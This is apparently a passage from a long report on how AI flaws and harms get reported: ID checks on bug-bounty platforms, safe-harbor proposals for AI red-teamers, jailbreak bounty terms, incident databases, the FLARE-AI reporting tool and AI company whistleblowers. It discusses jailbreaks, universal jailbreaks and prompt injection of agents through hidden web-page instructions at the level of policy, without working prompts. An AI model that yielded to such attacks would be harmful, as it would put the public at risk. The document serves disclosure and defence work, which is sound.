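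None of these measures would have helped curl's team much in late 2026, when its main burden was the many true reports of minor flaws.

### What researchers give up

The check excludes some people. HackerOne verifies only adults, though it tells younger researchers to ask its support staff about alternatives. If Veriff doesn't support a researcher's identity document, HackerOne makes no exceptions and won't check the document by hand. The researcher also has to turn off any VPN, a service that hides her internet address, during the check. Most people would find this a minor nuisance, but it is a lot to ask of someone who uses a VPN because her government watches security researchers.

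Even before, many people without acceptable documents could not have collected a bounty, but they could report a flaw to a paid programme and build up a score. Now they can do so only in unpaid programmes, which Bugcrowd recommends to newcomers who want to gain experience.

A data breach would also do more damage than before. A stolen list of screen names reveals little, but a list that matches them to passports would link a researcher's legal name to everything they have ever reported, including flaws in the products of companies or governments that resent the reports. Under the old rules, researchers who had never asked for money weren't on such a list. HackerOne uses a contractor, so two companies handle the documents instead of one, and researchers have to resubmit them every year.

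Researchers with a day job also worry about their employment contract, which may forbid paid work on the side or give the employer a claim to whatever they discover. The employer can't look up nightjar's name on HackerOne, but a leak or a court order could reveal it. What she reports may also give her away. If nightjar reports a flaw that only someone familiar with the bank's internal systems would notice, and the bank is her employer, the anonymity set may be a single team. Testers of AI systems also worry that the developer can close the account they work from.

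The objections would be weaker if a platform could limit each person to one account without learning who she is, which some cryptographic credentials are designed to do. Until platforms adopt such a method, a researcher who refuses to show ID can still use a company's unpaid programme, if it has one. If the company runs only a bounty, she has to find someone there who will read an unsolicited email.

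## AI red-team programmes: registration, account bans and legal protection

To test whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, a tester has to ask it for that help. The request breaks the developer's rules no matter who makes it, and the developer can close the tester's account. If the tester reports the chatbot's answer, the developer can use the prompts in the report to find that account. OpenAI and Anthropic let approved outsiders do such testing, but for biological threats they choose the testers in advance and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Google's bounty for its AI products excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

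### Suspended accounts and the chilling effect

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withhold most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, except in the case of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author who had helped to show that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Fees lost to suspensions can quickly reach hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard because the company also blocks credit cards and email addresses.

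It is hard to tell whether a suspension like this is retaliation. An automatic filter that bans anyone who types certain requests would ban critics and malicious users alike, and if the company gives no reason, the tester can't know why she was suspended. Either way, the penalty is worse for an honest tester, because she can lose access that the rest of her work depends on, while someone planning harm may lose only one of several accounts.

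The evidence that bans discourage research comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. Before trying a kind of test, many researchers waited to see what happened to the first people who tried it. They had reason to pick milder subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images. Some shared findings only with close contacts, which delayed wider disclosure.

This evidence is thin, because nobody counted the tests that didn't happen and the authors were arguing for a remedy. But they point out that they had spoken only to people who went ahead with safety research, so they missed anyone the rules had scared off entirely. Most of the testing they knew of also involved either OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama models. Researchers can download Llama and run it on their own computers, so no company can stop them by closing an account.

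### The safe harbor proposal of 2024

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises, one about lawsuits and one about accounts.

A developer would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under the main American anti-hacking law or the law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. It would also waive any terms of service that forbade the testing and, if someone else sued the researchers, make it known that they had acted in good faith. In return, researchers would test only the systems open to testing, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

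The fear of a hacking claim had some basis. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's research into its models amounted to hacking. A developer's promise of legal protection doesn't bind prosecutors, and in some places it is a crime to ask a model for certain images or videos.

The paper describes two ways to keep the technical promise not to penalise good-faith researchers' accounts. In the first, universities, charities or public bodies approve researchers before they start. In the second, researchers start without approval, and anyone whose account is suspended can appeal through a process with published criteria and results, ideally under independent review.

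The proposal focused most on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over this, so a company could withdraw its protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. The proposal would let a researcher justify her conduct in court afterwards, against rules published in advance. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, later put more of the burden on developers, who would refrain from legal action unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken the rules.

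### Which developers have adopted it

OpenAI responded first, extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft, although Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. In a July 2024 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI promised safe harbor for research on "model issues" if the research followed its policy, but refused to pay for jailbreaks.

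In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard text that other companies can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if third parties take action against them. The announcement doesn't mention account suspensions, but an exemption from the terms should remove the usual reason for them.

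Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor for conventional security research is on by default. HackerOne advises companies not to decide by themselves whether a researcher acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to "best practices and standards", but HackerOne names nobody to settle the dispute.

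Anthropic runs its public security bounty on HackerOne, but its policy of 7 May 2026 keeps the clause that Longpre and colleagues criticised. The clause offers legal protection to researchers who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the rules, and Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if they follow them. The policy excludes jailbreaks from the bounty and gives an email address for reporting them, so a tester who writes to that address can't be sure that the legal protection covers her.

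American prosecutors have left a similar gap. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the anti-hacking law. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). For example, a tester who gets a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice may not have found a security flaw.

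### What testers must give and what they may publish

OpenAI's biology programme pays the most, with up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful questions. In July 2026 OpenAI turned a series of short contests into this permanent private programme (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. For the preceding contest, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications under the NDA. OpenAI invited "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" to that contest and also considered new applicants.

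Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is similar. Approved testers get free access to a model to test and a set of harmful biology questions, and they earn money for a jailbreak that gets the model to answer them. They may tell people, including on a CV, that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to name other participants or to disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

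Anthropic set up its channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks in the summer of 2026, after the US government had cut off access to its model Claude Fable 5 within days of launch over an alleged jailbreak. The channel's terms, described in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), are the most open of the three.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cybersecurity |
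|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | approved applicants | approved applicants | anyone |
| Accounts needed | existing ChatGPT account | HackerOne account and a Claude account tied to it | reports go through HackerOne |
| NDA | yes | yes | no |
| What testers may publish | nothing from the tests without consent | only that they take part | findings, once they have agreed the timing |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | none |

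Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two channels better than the severity of the risks does. Part of the difference may simply be because Anthropic gives its biology testers a list of questions that it would not want circulated. That is a reason to keep the questions secret, but not to hide the existence of a jailbreak that no longer works.

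OpenAI also opened a public bounty for safety problems in March (OpenAI, 2026). It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, for instance after reading hostile instructions hidden in a web page, but it leaves jailbreaks to the private programmes. It runs on Bugcrowd, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Bugcrowd now checks ID for most of its paid programmes. OpenAI will also pay for ways to evade its account bans, and a researcher looking for one behaves just like a banned user trying to get back in.

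Google has no comparable programme for jailbreaks. Its AI bounty pays up to $30,000 for a single flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says that jailbreaks don't qualify, although Google encourages people to report them. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on users is hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same.

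Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons that Google offers instead. A user can mark an answer as unsafe without vetting or an NDA, but she gets no receipt or credit and has nowhere to describe the method she used to get the answer.

Credit is easier to get for ordinary security flaws. If a reporter agrees, Anthropic will name her in anything it publishes about her finding. Otherwise, it promises to keep her name confidential unless the law requires disclosure. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI promised to credit the first person whose report led to a change in its code or configuration.

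Anthropic also ran an open jailbreak challenge in 2025. It drew 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats with the model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. HackerOne did not yet require ID from unpaid members, so participants who won nothing could be known only by their screen names. Anthropic had invited them to attack the model, so the usual reason for a ban did not apply. But unlike independent researchers, who choose their own questions, participants could test only what Anthropic had chosen for the eight levels.

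### What registration protects, and what it reveals

Suppose nightjar, the invented bug hunter from the last section, wants to test a model for dangerous answers. If she uses an ordinary account, the developer doesn't know she is a researcher and may ban her. Longpre and Appel recommend forms that let her report anonymously and still answer questions, but her prompts could identify her account. If she registers first, the developer knows her requests are tests. But it can turn her away before she begins, and if it accepts her, it can see everything she tries, including experiments she would rather not report.

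That power to refuse matters because it lets the developer choose its own critics. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programmes. Applicants without such contacts might hear nothing. Anthropic (2025) said it made an earlier bounty invitation-only so that it could give every participant timely feedback. A small staff does have to limit the number of reports, but the company could limit reports per person without choosing who takes part.

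Registration doesn't always reveal a legal name. In Anthropic's public security bounty, researchers open test accounts with email aliases from HackerOne and attach their HackerOne screen names to every request. Anthropic can then tell their tests from real attacks without knowing who they are. Its biology programme uses the same aliases but also requires an NDA. Anthropic presumably learns who the signatories are, because a contract would be hard to enforce against a screen name.

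In the version of the safe harbor where universities approve researchers, the developer would learn less about each researcher. The university would know nightjar's name and let her use its access key, and the developer would see only that a request came from the university. Longpre and colleagues cite the University of Michigan, which already fills this role for researchers who want Meta's social media data. But the university would be responsible for any misuse of its key, so one careless tester could cause all her colleagues to lose access. The developer would also still decide which universities to trust, and could exclude the most critical ones.

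An appeals process lets a researcher stay unregistered for longer. She has to explain herself only if the developer suspends her account, much as an anonymous tipster to the SEC has to give her name only before collecting an award. But her work stops while she waits for a decision, and she may not have kept the records she needs to prove good faith.

Anthropic's current scheme for security professionals asks for the most identification, and participants can still lose access. The company's safeguards block much legitimate security work, and its *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes them for people it has checked. An independent researcher needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Once approved, she can analyse malicious software and confirm vulnerabilities, but only organisations can apply for the tiers that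 allow attack tools or tests of critical infrastructure. Anthropic retains data on participants' use by default to watch for misuse, and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Why developers want to know the tester

Developers argue that for some requests, only the identity of the person asking separates research from crime. A professional testing a bank's defences and a thief who wants to rob it need the same help from a model. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It planned to block such requests on Fable 5 for everyone until it could allow them only for "known good actors".

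If testers could get an exemption from the safeguards simply by calling themselves researchers, terrorists could get one the same way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attacks.

Knowing a tester's name also helps a developer keep a dangerous method secret until it has fixed the problem. A tester who has signed an NDA in her own name risks a lawsuit if she publishes early, while someone known only by a screen name risks much less. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks includes a score for how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A method that is already public gets the highest score, and one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential can get zero. The company therefore has a reason to care who found a jailbreak even when it can reproduce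 the jailbreak itself.

These are good reasons to check who receives special access or hazardous material, but weaker reasons to refuse reports from people who haven't applied. Those people have already found a flaw with an ordinary account, and refusing their reports leaves it open to anyone else who finds it.

### The independent testers' reply

Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, accept identity checks and some secrecy, and don't ask for anonymity. They complain that testers give up a great deal and get little protection or influence in return.

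Developers can follow up with a researcher who gives a name, but they don't have to. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a description of a universal jailbreak to the safety-reporting address of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release and has contacts inside them, but in its experience they dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for fixes.

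The claim that outsiders have no safe way to report biological jailbreaks except through a bounty is a little too strong. In January 2026 Anthropic had a web form for reporting universal jailbreaks that could reveal information about biological threats. But a form is safe for testers only if the developer also promises not to punish them for the testing, and the disputes over safe harbor are about that promise.

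Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most to permanent NDAs. Testers who refuse to sign may publish on X, where attackers can read the method before the developer has fixed the flaw. Others may drop the work. One Hacker News commenter interested in OpenAI's biology bounty wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A strict NDA may also stop a tester from warning another developer whose model has the same flaw.

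Under this proposal, an NDA could cover harmful answers and full prompts, but testers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. Each developer would publish its standard for grading jailbreaks, since a company that grades its own failures has a reason to mark them as minor. Ideally, an independent expert would hear appeals.

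In the longer term, they want an outside body to check testers' identities, grade their reports, notify every affected developer at once and pay rewards from a fund that the developers finance. They don't say whether this body would give developers the testers' names. It wouldn't have to, because it could relay questions and payments, as a lawyer does for an anonymous SEC tipster, and hold testers to the agreed period of secrecy. Developers would lose control over who tests their models, which may make them reluctant to finance the fund.

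The model for this body is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI as a working tool in July 2026. It can already send reports of AI flaws to the center, but developers don't have to respond to them.

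## AI flaw forms and incident databases: what they ask of reporters

Only three of the 12 AI reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed before building FLARE-AI accept anonymous reports: a form for security flaws in Anthropic's products, the CERT Coordination Center's system, and the one that collects reports for the AI Incident Database. The database can accept anonymous submissions because it relies almost entirely on published accounts, which its editors can read for themselves. Relying on published accounts also excludes most of what only insiders know.

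### The survey of 12 systems

The researchers chose the most prominently discussed reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. For each, they counted the questions, noted which were compulsory, and recorded whether the organisation shared reports with others or had a way to make them public. They classed a system as anonymous if people could submit a report without disclosing their identity.

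Seven of the 12 show how much the forms differ. AIAAIC and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) are public catalogues of AI failures. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, collects reports mainly of attacks on AI systems.

| System | Accepts unnamed reports | Required fields | All fields | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | yes | 5 | 9–20 | yes |
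| CERT Coordination Center | yes | 13 | 23–29 | yes |
| AI Incident Database | yes | 7 | 19 | yes |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | no | 4 | 7 | yes |
| AIAAIC | no | 9 | 10 | yes |
| AVID | no | 6 | 13–19 | yes |
| MITRE | no | 15 | 53 | no |

A short form may still require reporters to identify themselves. CERT requires 13 answers but lets reporters stay anonymous, while OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd requires only four but doesn't allow anonymity.

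The count of three in 12 has two limitations. One of the 12, a reporting framework from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), doesn't take submissions from the public, though some governments use it internally. The yes-or-no test also ignores who would learn the reporter's name, so AIAAIC, which promises to handle reports in confidence, gets the same "no" as a system that would publish the name.

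The results are also getting old. The researchers checked seven of the systems, including Anthropic's and CERT's, on 20 July 2025, and the other two in January 2026. Anthropic's entry is the most likely to mislead readers now, because HackerOne's ID rule covers the company's paid bounty but not unpaid disclosure forms like the one in the survey. Anyone who wants to stay unnamed therefore has to use the unpaid route, if Anthropic still offers it.

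AI researchers told the survey team that they often didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. They also said it was unclear whether the various systems would let them stay anonymous, publish their findings or have those findings passed on.

### From news article to incident record

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a child fell ill after an online pharmacy's chatbot recommended an adult's dose of a painkiller. A reader with no connection to the pharmacy wants to add the case to the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the steps.

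A reporter first searches the database to check whether somebody has already added the event. If nobody has, she enters the web address, title, author, publication date and full text of an article about it, and marks the submission as an incident. If it describes a hazard that hasn't yet led to harm or a near miss, she marks it as an "issue" instead. The database also records the reporter and her affiliation, but she can submit without naming herself.

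An editor compares the entry with the article and then works through five questions:

- whether there was a specific event;
- whether an AI system was involved;
- whether that system helped to cause the harm;
- whether there was real harm or a credible near miss;
- whether the evidence is adequate.

For the third question, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If the parent had given the child the tablets before consulting the chatbot, the case would fail this test. None of the five questions is about the person who sent in the article.

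The editor then writes a neutral title and a description of about 500 characters, with words such as "reportedly" where the facts are in dispute. The database records public allegations of harm, and its editors don't decide whether each one is true. If a second newspaper covers the same child, or the family sues, editors normally attach the new document to the existing record.

The child's family has less control than the submitter, because anyone can send in an article about them. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to favour anonymity for harmed people whose names add nothing to the account, using a general label such as "elderly scam victims". The summary then omits the name, but the linked article may still include it.

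Submitters who want credit can get a lot of it. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a leaderboard and a calendar that shows each submitter's submissions by day. A volunteer may enjoy this, but an employee who submits articles about her own company under her own name gives her colleagues a dated list of them.

Credit probably matters most to regular contributors. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues thank 96 named submitters for a collection of more than 3,300 reports, an average of about 34 each if they submitted all of them. The total was 6,173 in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026).

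Anonymous contributions don't seem to count for less. Paeth and colleagues cite several of the database's records with "Anonymous" in place of a person's name. One covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which families were falsely accused of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal led the government to resign. A reader who doubts that record can check the reports attached to it, and would learn little more from the submitter's name.

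### What published sources leave out

Someone else has usually decided whom to believe before an article reaches the database. If a pharmacist tells a journalist about the chatbot, the journalist can learn her name, confirm that she works for the pharmacy and leave her name out of the article. Her report is confidential, and the database's editors never have to deal with her.

Editors consider who published the information. They prefer primary documents, such as court filings and regulators' notices, then independent reporting with clear sourcing, then specialised or local sources. They use a firsthand social media post only if it is the sole direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. Someone could set up a fake news site to get a false story in, but that takes more work than submitting a false report through a form.

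The arrangement depends on events becoming public. Atherton and McGregor warn that harms inside private organisations may be underrepresented, and that a lack of records doesn't show a lack of incidents. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, thinks databases built on media reports probably capture a small fraction of all incidents. Paeth and colleagues explain that even for recorded incidents, editors often can't find out how the developer had configured the system or how many people it harmed.

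The tester who found the pharmacy flaw in her spare time would struggle to get it into the incident database. Her finding counts as an issue rather than an incident because nobody has fallen ill, and she would need a published account of it. She could write one herself, but would have to decide whose name to put on it. If she included the exact question so that others could check her claim, she would also show them how to get the dangerous answer.

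Many near misses don't qualify either. Editors would include a case where a bank employee stopped a customer from paying a scammer who had used a cloned voice, because someone outside the AI system prevented the loss. They would usually leave out a robot that detected its own abnormal movement and shut down, or a legal brief with invented citations that a colleague caught before the firm filed it. The excluded cases are useful to anyone trying to prevent future failures, but they are unlikely to make the news.

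Companies could fill some of this gap. The AI Incident Database's *Introducing AI Incident Responses* describes a form on which organisations involved in an incident can give their own account and get credit for doing so. But a company has little to gain by drawing attention to an incident nobody has heard about. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes voluntary reporting from citizen reporting, by the public, journalists and watchdogs, and from mandatory reporting, which regulations require of organisations. Mandatory reports could cover incidents that no journalist hears of. Paeth and colleagues expect these reports to have gaps too, because even a developer's logs may be incomplete or destroyed.

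### AIAAIC, AVID and MITRE

AIAAIC, which independent researchers run, also relies on published sources but has the opposite rule on names. *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, its submission form as of November 2025, requires an email address and the reporter's "(real) first and last name". On the form, AIAAIC promises to handle all reports "in strict confidence", so they count as confidential reports.

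The name seems to add little. The same form requires links to trusted coverage of the incident, so staff can check the story without relying on the reporter, and they could use the email address to ask questions. A real name might discourage pranks, but staff can't tell from the form whether a name is false, so the rule probably deters fewer dishonest people than cautious ones.

AVID and MITRE have a better case for asking. AVID collects cases from its users, who may be describing something they found themselves and that no journalist has examined. MITRE asks for far more detail than the other systems, and someone who fills in even part of its 53-field form is likely to leave MITRE with questions. MITRE doesn't publish reports, so a reporter's name is less likely to become public, but it does share them with other organisations. The reporter has to trust MITRE to remove her name before sharing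 the report, or trust those organisations to keep it private.

### Checking the evidence instead of the name

The *Agent Incident Registry*, run by the AI security company Enkrypt AI, collects reports of AI agent failures. Its form has one field for contact details, which the company doesn't publish and uses only for questions about the source, and another for public credit, where the submitter can write "Anonymous". Every record needs a source that staff can retrieve, containing a sentence that confirms what happened. Staff quarantine any record they can't verify, whoever submitted it.

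A developer that receives a report of a new flaw directly has no article to read, but it can try to reproduce the flaw. With a chatbot, one attempt may not be enough, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that reports state how often the relevant prompts produce the bad output.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot recommends the adult dose in 3% of attempts. A developer who tries the question 20 times has about a 54% chance of never seeing the error, and might dismiss an unsigned report as an invention. If the tester writes that she saw it three times in 100 attempts, the developer knows to try more often. A developer who tries 100 times has about a 5% chance of missing it. The tester's name would not help the developer reproduce the error, although a reputation for accurate reports might persuade someone to keep trying.

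Organisers tested reports of this kind at the hacker conference DEF CON. Participants received a description of a model's intended use and scope, and had to submit statistically valid reports of where it fell short. An independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues cite the event as evidence that structured testing by outsiders can work at scale, but the event doesn't show whether anonymous reports would have fared as well as named ones.

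Evidence can't always replace a name. A developer can't reproduce an employee's claim that managers ignored a warning. For sexual images of children, possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. FLARE-AI asks at the start whether a report involves such material and, if so, directs the person to specialised authorities and blocks the normal submission. Child safety experts suggested accepting a separate, sanitised report without the prompts and images, though this would leave the recipient with much less to check.

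### FLARE-AI's optional contact field

An early version of FLARE-AI required contact details. Longpre and colleagues made them optional after hearing that the requirement would stop people from reporting anonymously. The tool still strongly encourages reporters to leave an address and explains how the report's recipient could use it.

FLARE-AI also lets people write a report without submitting it to anyone. The reporter answers the questions, downloads the finished file and decides whether to send it. By default, the server keeps no copy. If she wants FLARE-AI to deliver the report, she chooses the recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases.

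The technical appendix may conflict with the optional field. It lists a "reporter identifier" among the six core items that every report must contain, and the form also has six required fields. The sample report in the appendix includes an email address in plain text. There is no conflict if the identifier is a random string, but a reporter shouldn't assume that it is. She can download the file before sending it and check whether it contains her address.

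The appendix also says that FLARE-AI protects reporters by hashing their identifiers. A hash function turns an email address into a string of characters that nobody can directly turn back into the address. Unless the designers add something that varies, the same address always produces the same string, which works as a pseudonym. Someone who received 20 reports of the same flaw could then tell whether they came from 20 people or from one, without learning any names.

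Hashing an email address is weak protection against somebody who already has a list of suspects. A company with 5,000 employees could hash all their addresses in well under a second and look for a match. Mixing a secret value into each address before hashing would prevent this, as long as the company didn't learn the secret. Nobody can send a message to a hash, so a reporter who wants a reply has to give the recipient a working address or some other way to reply.

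Other optional fields can identify a reporter who leaves the contact field empty. One is for a session identifier, which helps the developer diagnose the flaw but also links the report to the account that had the conversation. Developers also asked for the reporter's country, partly to meet their obligations under European law. A country alone reveals little unless few people there have access to the system, in which case it could considerably narrow down who filed the report.

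If a report includes the reporter's address, sending it to many organisations creates a further risk, because any of them could leak it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) point out in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a flaw may affect a dozen or more organisations, and that filling in all their forms could take a day or longer. FLARE-AI is meant to replace that work with a single submission, which a dozen organisations may then receive. Its design limits the risk by giving incident databases only public information, while developers get the full technical details. The risk was still small at the launch in July 2026 because only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

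### What recipients lose when they can't reply

Some missing details matter more than others. A developer can often work out which version of a model produced an answer, especially if the reporter includes the date, but it can't work out what the reporter plans to do next. Recipients told the survey team that they urgently need to know whether a reporter has published a flaw or is about to, because that determines how quickly they must act. Only CERT's and Google's forms included a question about this.

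Adding that question to every form would help with anonymous reports, but it wouldn't let the reporter and the developer negotiate. If the pharmacy tester writes that she will publish in a week and the repair needs ten days, the developer has no way to ask her to wait three more days or to test the repair.

The developer also can't ask what else she tried. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who spot a problem in one system don't usually look for the same weakness in other companies' products. If the tester had tried her question on three other chatbots, that would be worth knowing, but she might not think to mention it.

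A reply channel that doesn't require a name can solve much of this. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing work inside companies, has added one for AI problems. According to its *Report an AI case anonymously*, someone who files a report receives a number and a key, which work like the case number and passcode on a corporate hotline. She can file through the anonymous reporting page without having a role in the company's system. This seems safer than using the employee portal, which requires one.

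The scheme probably shares the hotlines' main weakness, which is that most anonymous reporters never return to their case. It also works better for a report sent to one company than to a dozen. A tester who has sent her finding through FLARE-AI would need either a separate key for each recipient or a single place where they could all post questions.

### A federal flaw database

In 2026 Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced a bill in the US House that could lead to a much larger public collection. According to an article republished by traeai, it would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of those flaws. The article reports that FLARE-AI's leaders said this would encourage developers to fix their systems and let users compare how safe different systems are for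 a given purpose.

As with hospitals' error reports, raw totals would not make a fair comparison. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating incident counts as safety rates without knowing how much people use each system. Reports that nobody can trace make fair comparison harder, because a competitor's staff could file the same complaint many times. The article also mentions the risk of a flood of reports, many about minor problems.

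Congress or NIST would have to decide whether reporters give their names and who may see them. A public list of flaws could leave out reporters' names, and NIST could check many of the flaws by reproducing them. If NIST collected names, they would become government records, which people could request under freedom of information law and a court could order NIST to hand over. That law has an exemption for personal privacy, but reporters would have to rely on officials and judges to apply it.

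Like NASA, NIST doesn't regulate the companies whose failures it would record, which would reassure a developer more than an employee. The bill will lapse unless it passes before a new Congress convenes in January 2027.

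## AI company employees who spoke out: signed and unsigned warnings

An engineer who sees her company skip a safety test can't prove it by giving others a question to type in, as the pharmacy tester could. She has only her word and perhaps some confidential documents, and the company she would accuse pays her salary. Since 2024, staff at the largest AI companies have published both signed and unsigned warnings. Most of the warnings that influenced politicians were signed, but the people with the most to lose tended not to sign. Omitting a name also does little to hide a writer who describes something only a small team knew.

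### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, and the other six signed as "Anonymous", each listed as a current or former OpenAI employee.

| Signers | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 |
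| Former employees | 6 | 2 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Readers had to trust that these four existed and worked there, and the named signers in effect vouched for them.

The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no punishment of such criticism through people's vested economic benefits;
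- a "verifiably anonymous" process for raising concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns in public if they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers did not define "verifiably anonymous". It could mean that staff can check that nobody can trace them, or that the recipient can check that an unnamed reporter works at the company. In the fourth request, the signers also accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it before going to the public. A company that wants to keep its problems out of the press therefore has its own reason to build one.

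Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for calling OpenAI reckless but offering few details. The signers blamed broad confidentiality agreements, which stopped them from taking concerns to anyone except the companies. Readers could tell from the names that the signers had been in a position to know something, but couldn't check what it was.

### Kokotajlo's equity and what OpenAI changed

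Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher and one of the seven named signers, left OpenAI in spring 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused could lose their equity, Quartz reported. Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk shares that, by his account, made up most of his family's wealth.

In May 2024, before the letter appeared but after Vox had made these terms public, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise. It also said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. If that is true, Kokotajlo did not lose the shares he risked, though he could not have known this when he refused the terms.

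OpenAI's answer on an anonymous channel was more limited. It said that staff already had an anonymous hotline and could turn to its Safety and Security Committee, which included many of its board members. The company had announced the committee only a week before the letter, according to VentureBeat. In October 2024 it also published its internal policy on raising concerns. These steps gave staff a way to reach the board, but the signers had asked for a route to regulators and an independent organisation as well. (Some governments have since opened channels of their own.)

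### Dismissals with two explanations

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, told colleagues that she opposed a planned "adult mode" for sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. She also thought the company's safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* relays both sides' accounts from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee and said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false".

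Landymore hints that the accusation concerned a mentoring programme for women that the executive had started, but offers no evidence. The timing also reveals little about why she was dismissed, because an executive who writes the rules for products will often have objected to one recently. Beri and Baker argue that publicity can deter retaliation, but it could not have protected her because the public heard about her objections only after she had gone.

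In the second case, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the July intrusion into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research organisation OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

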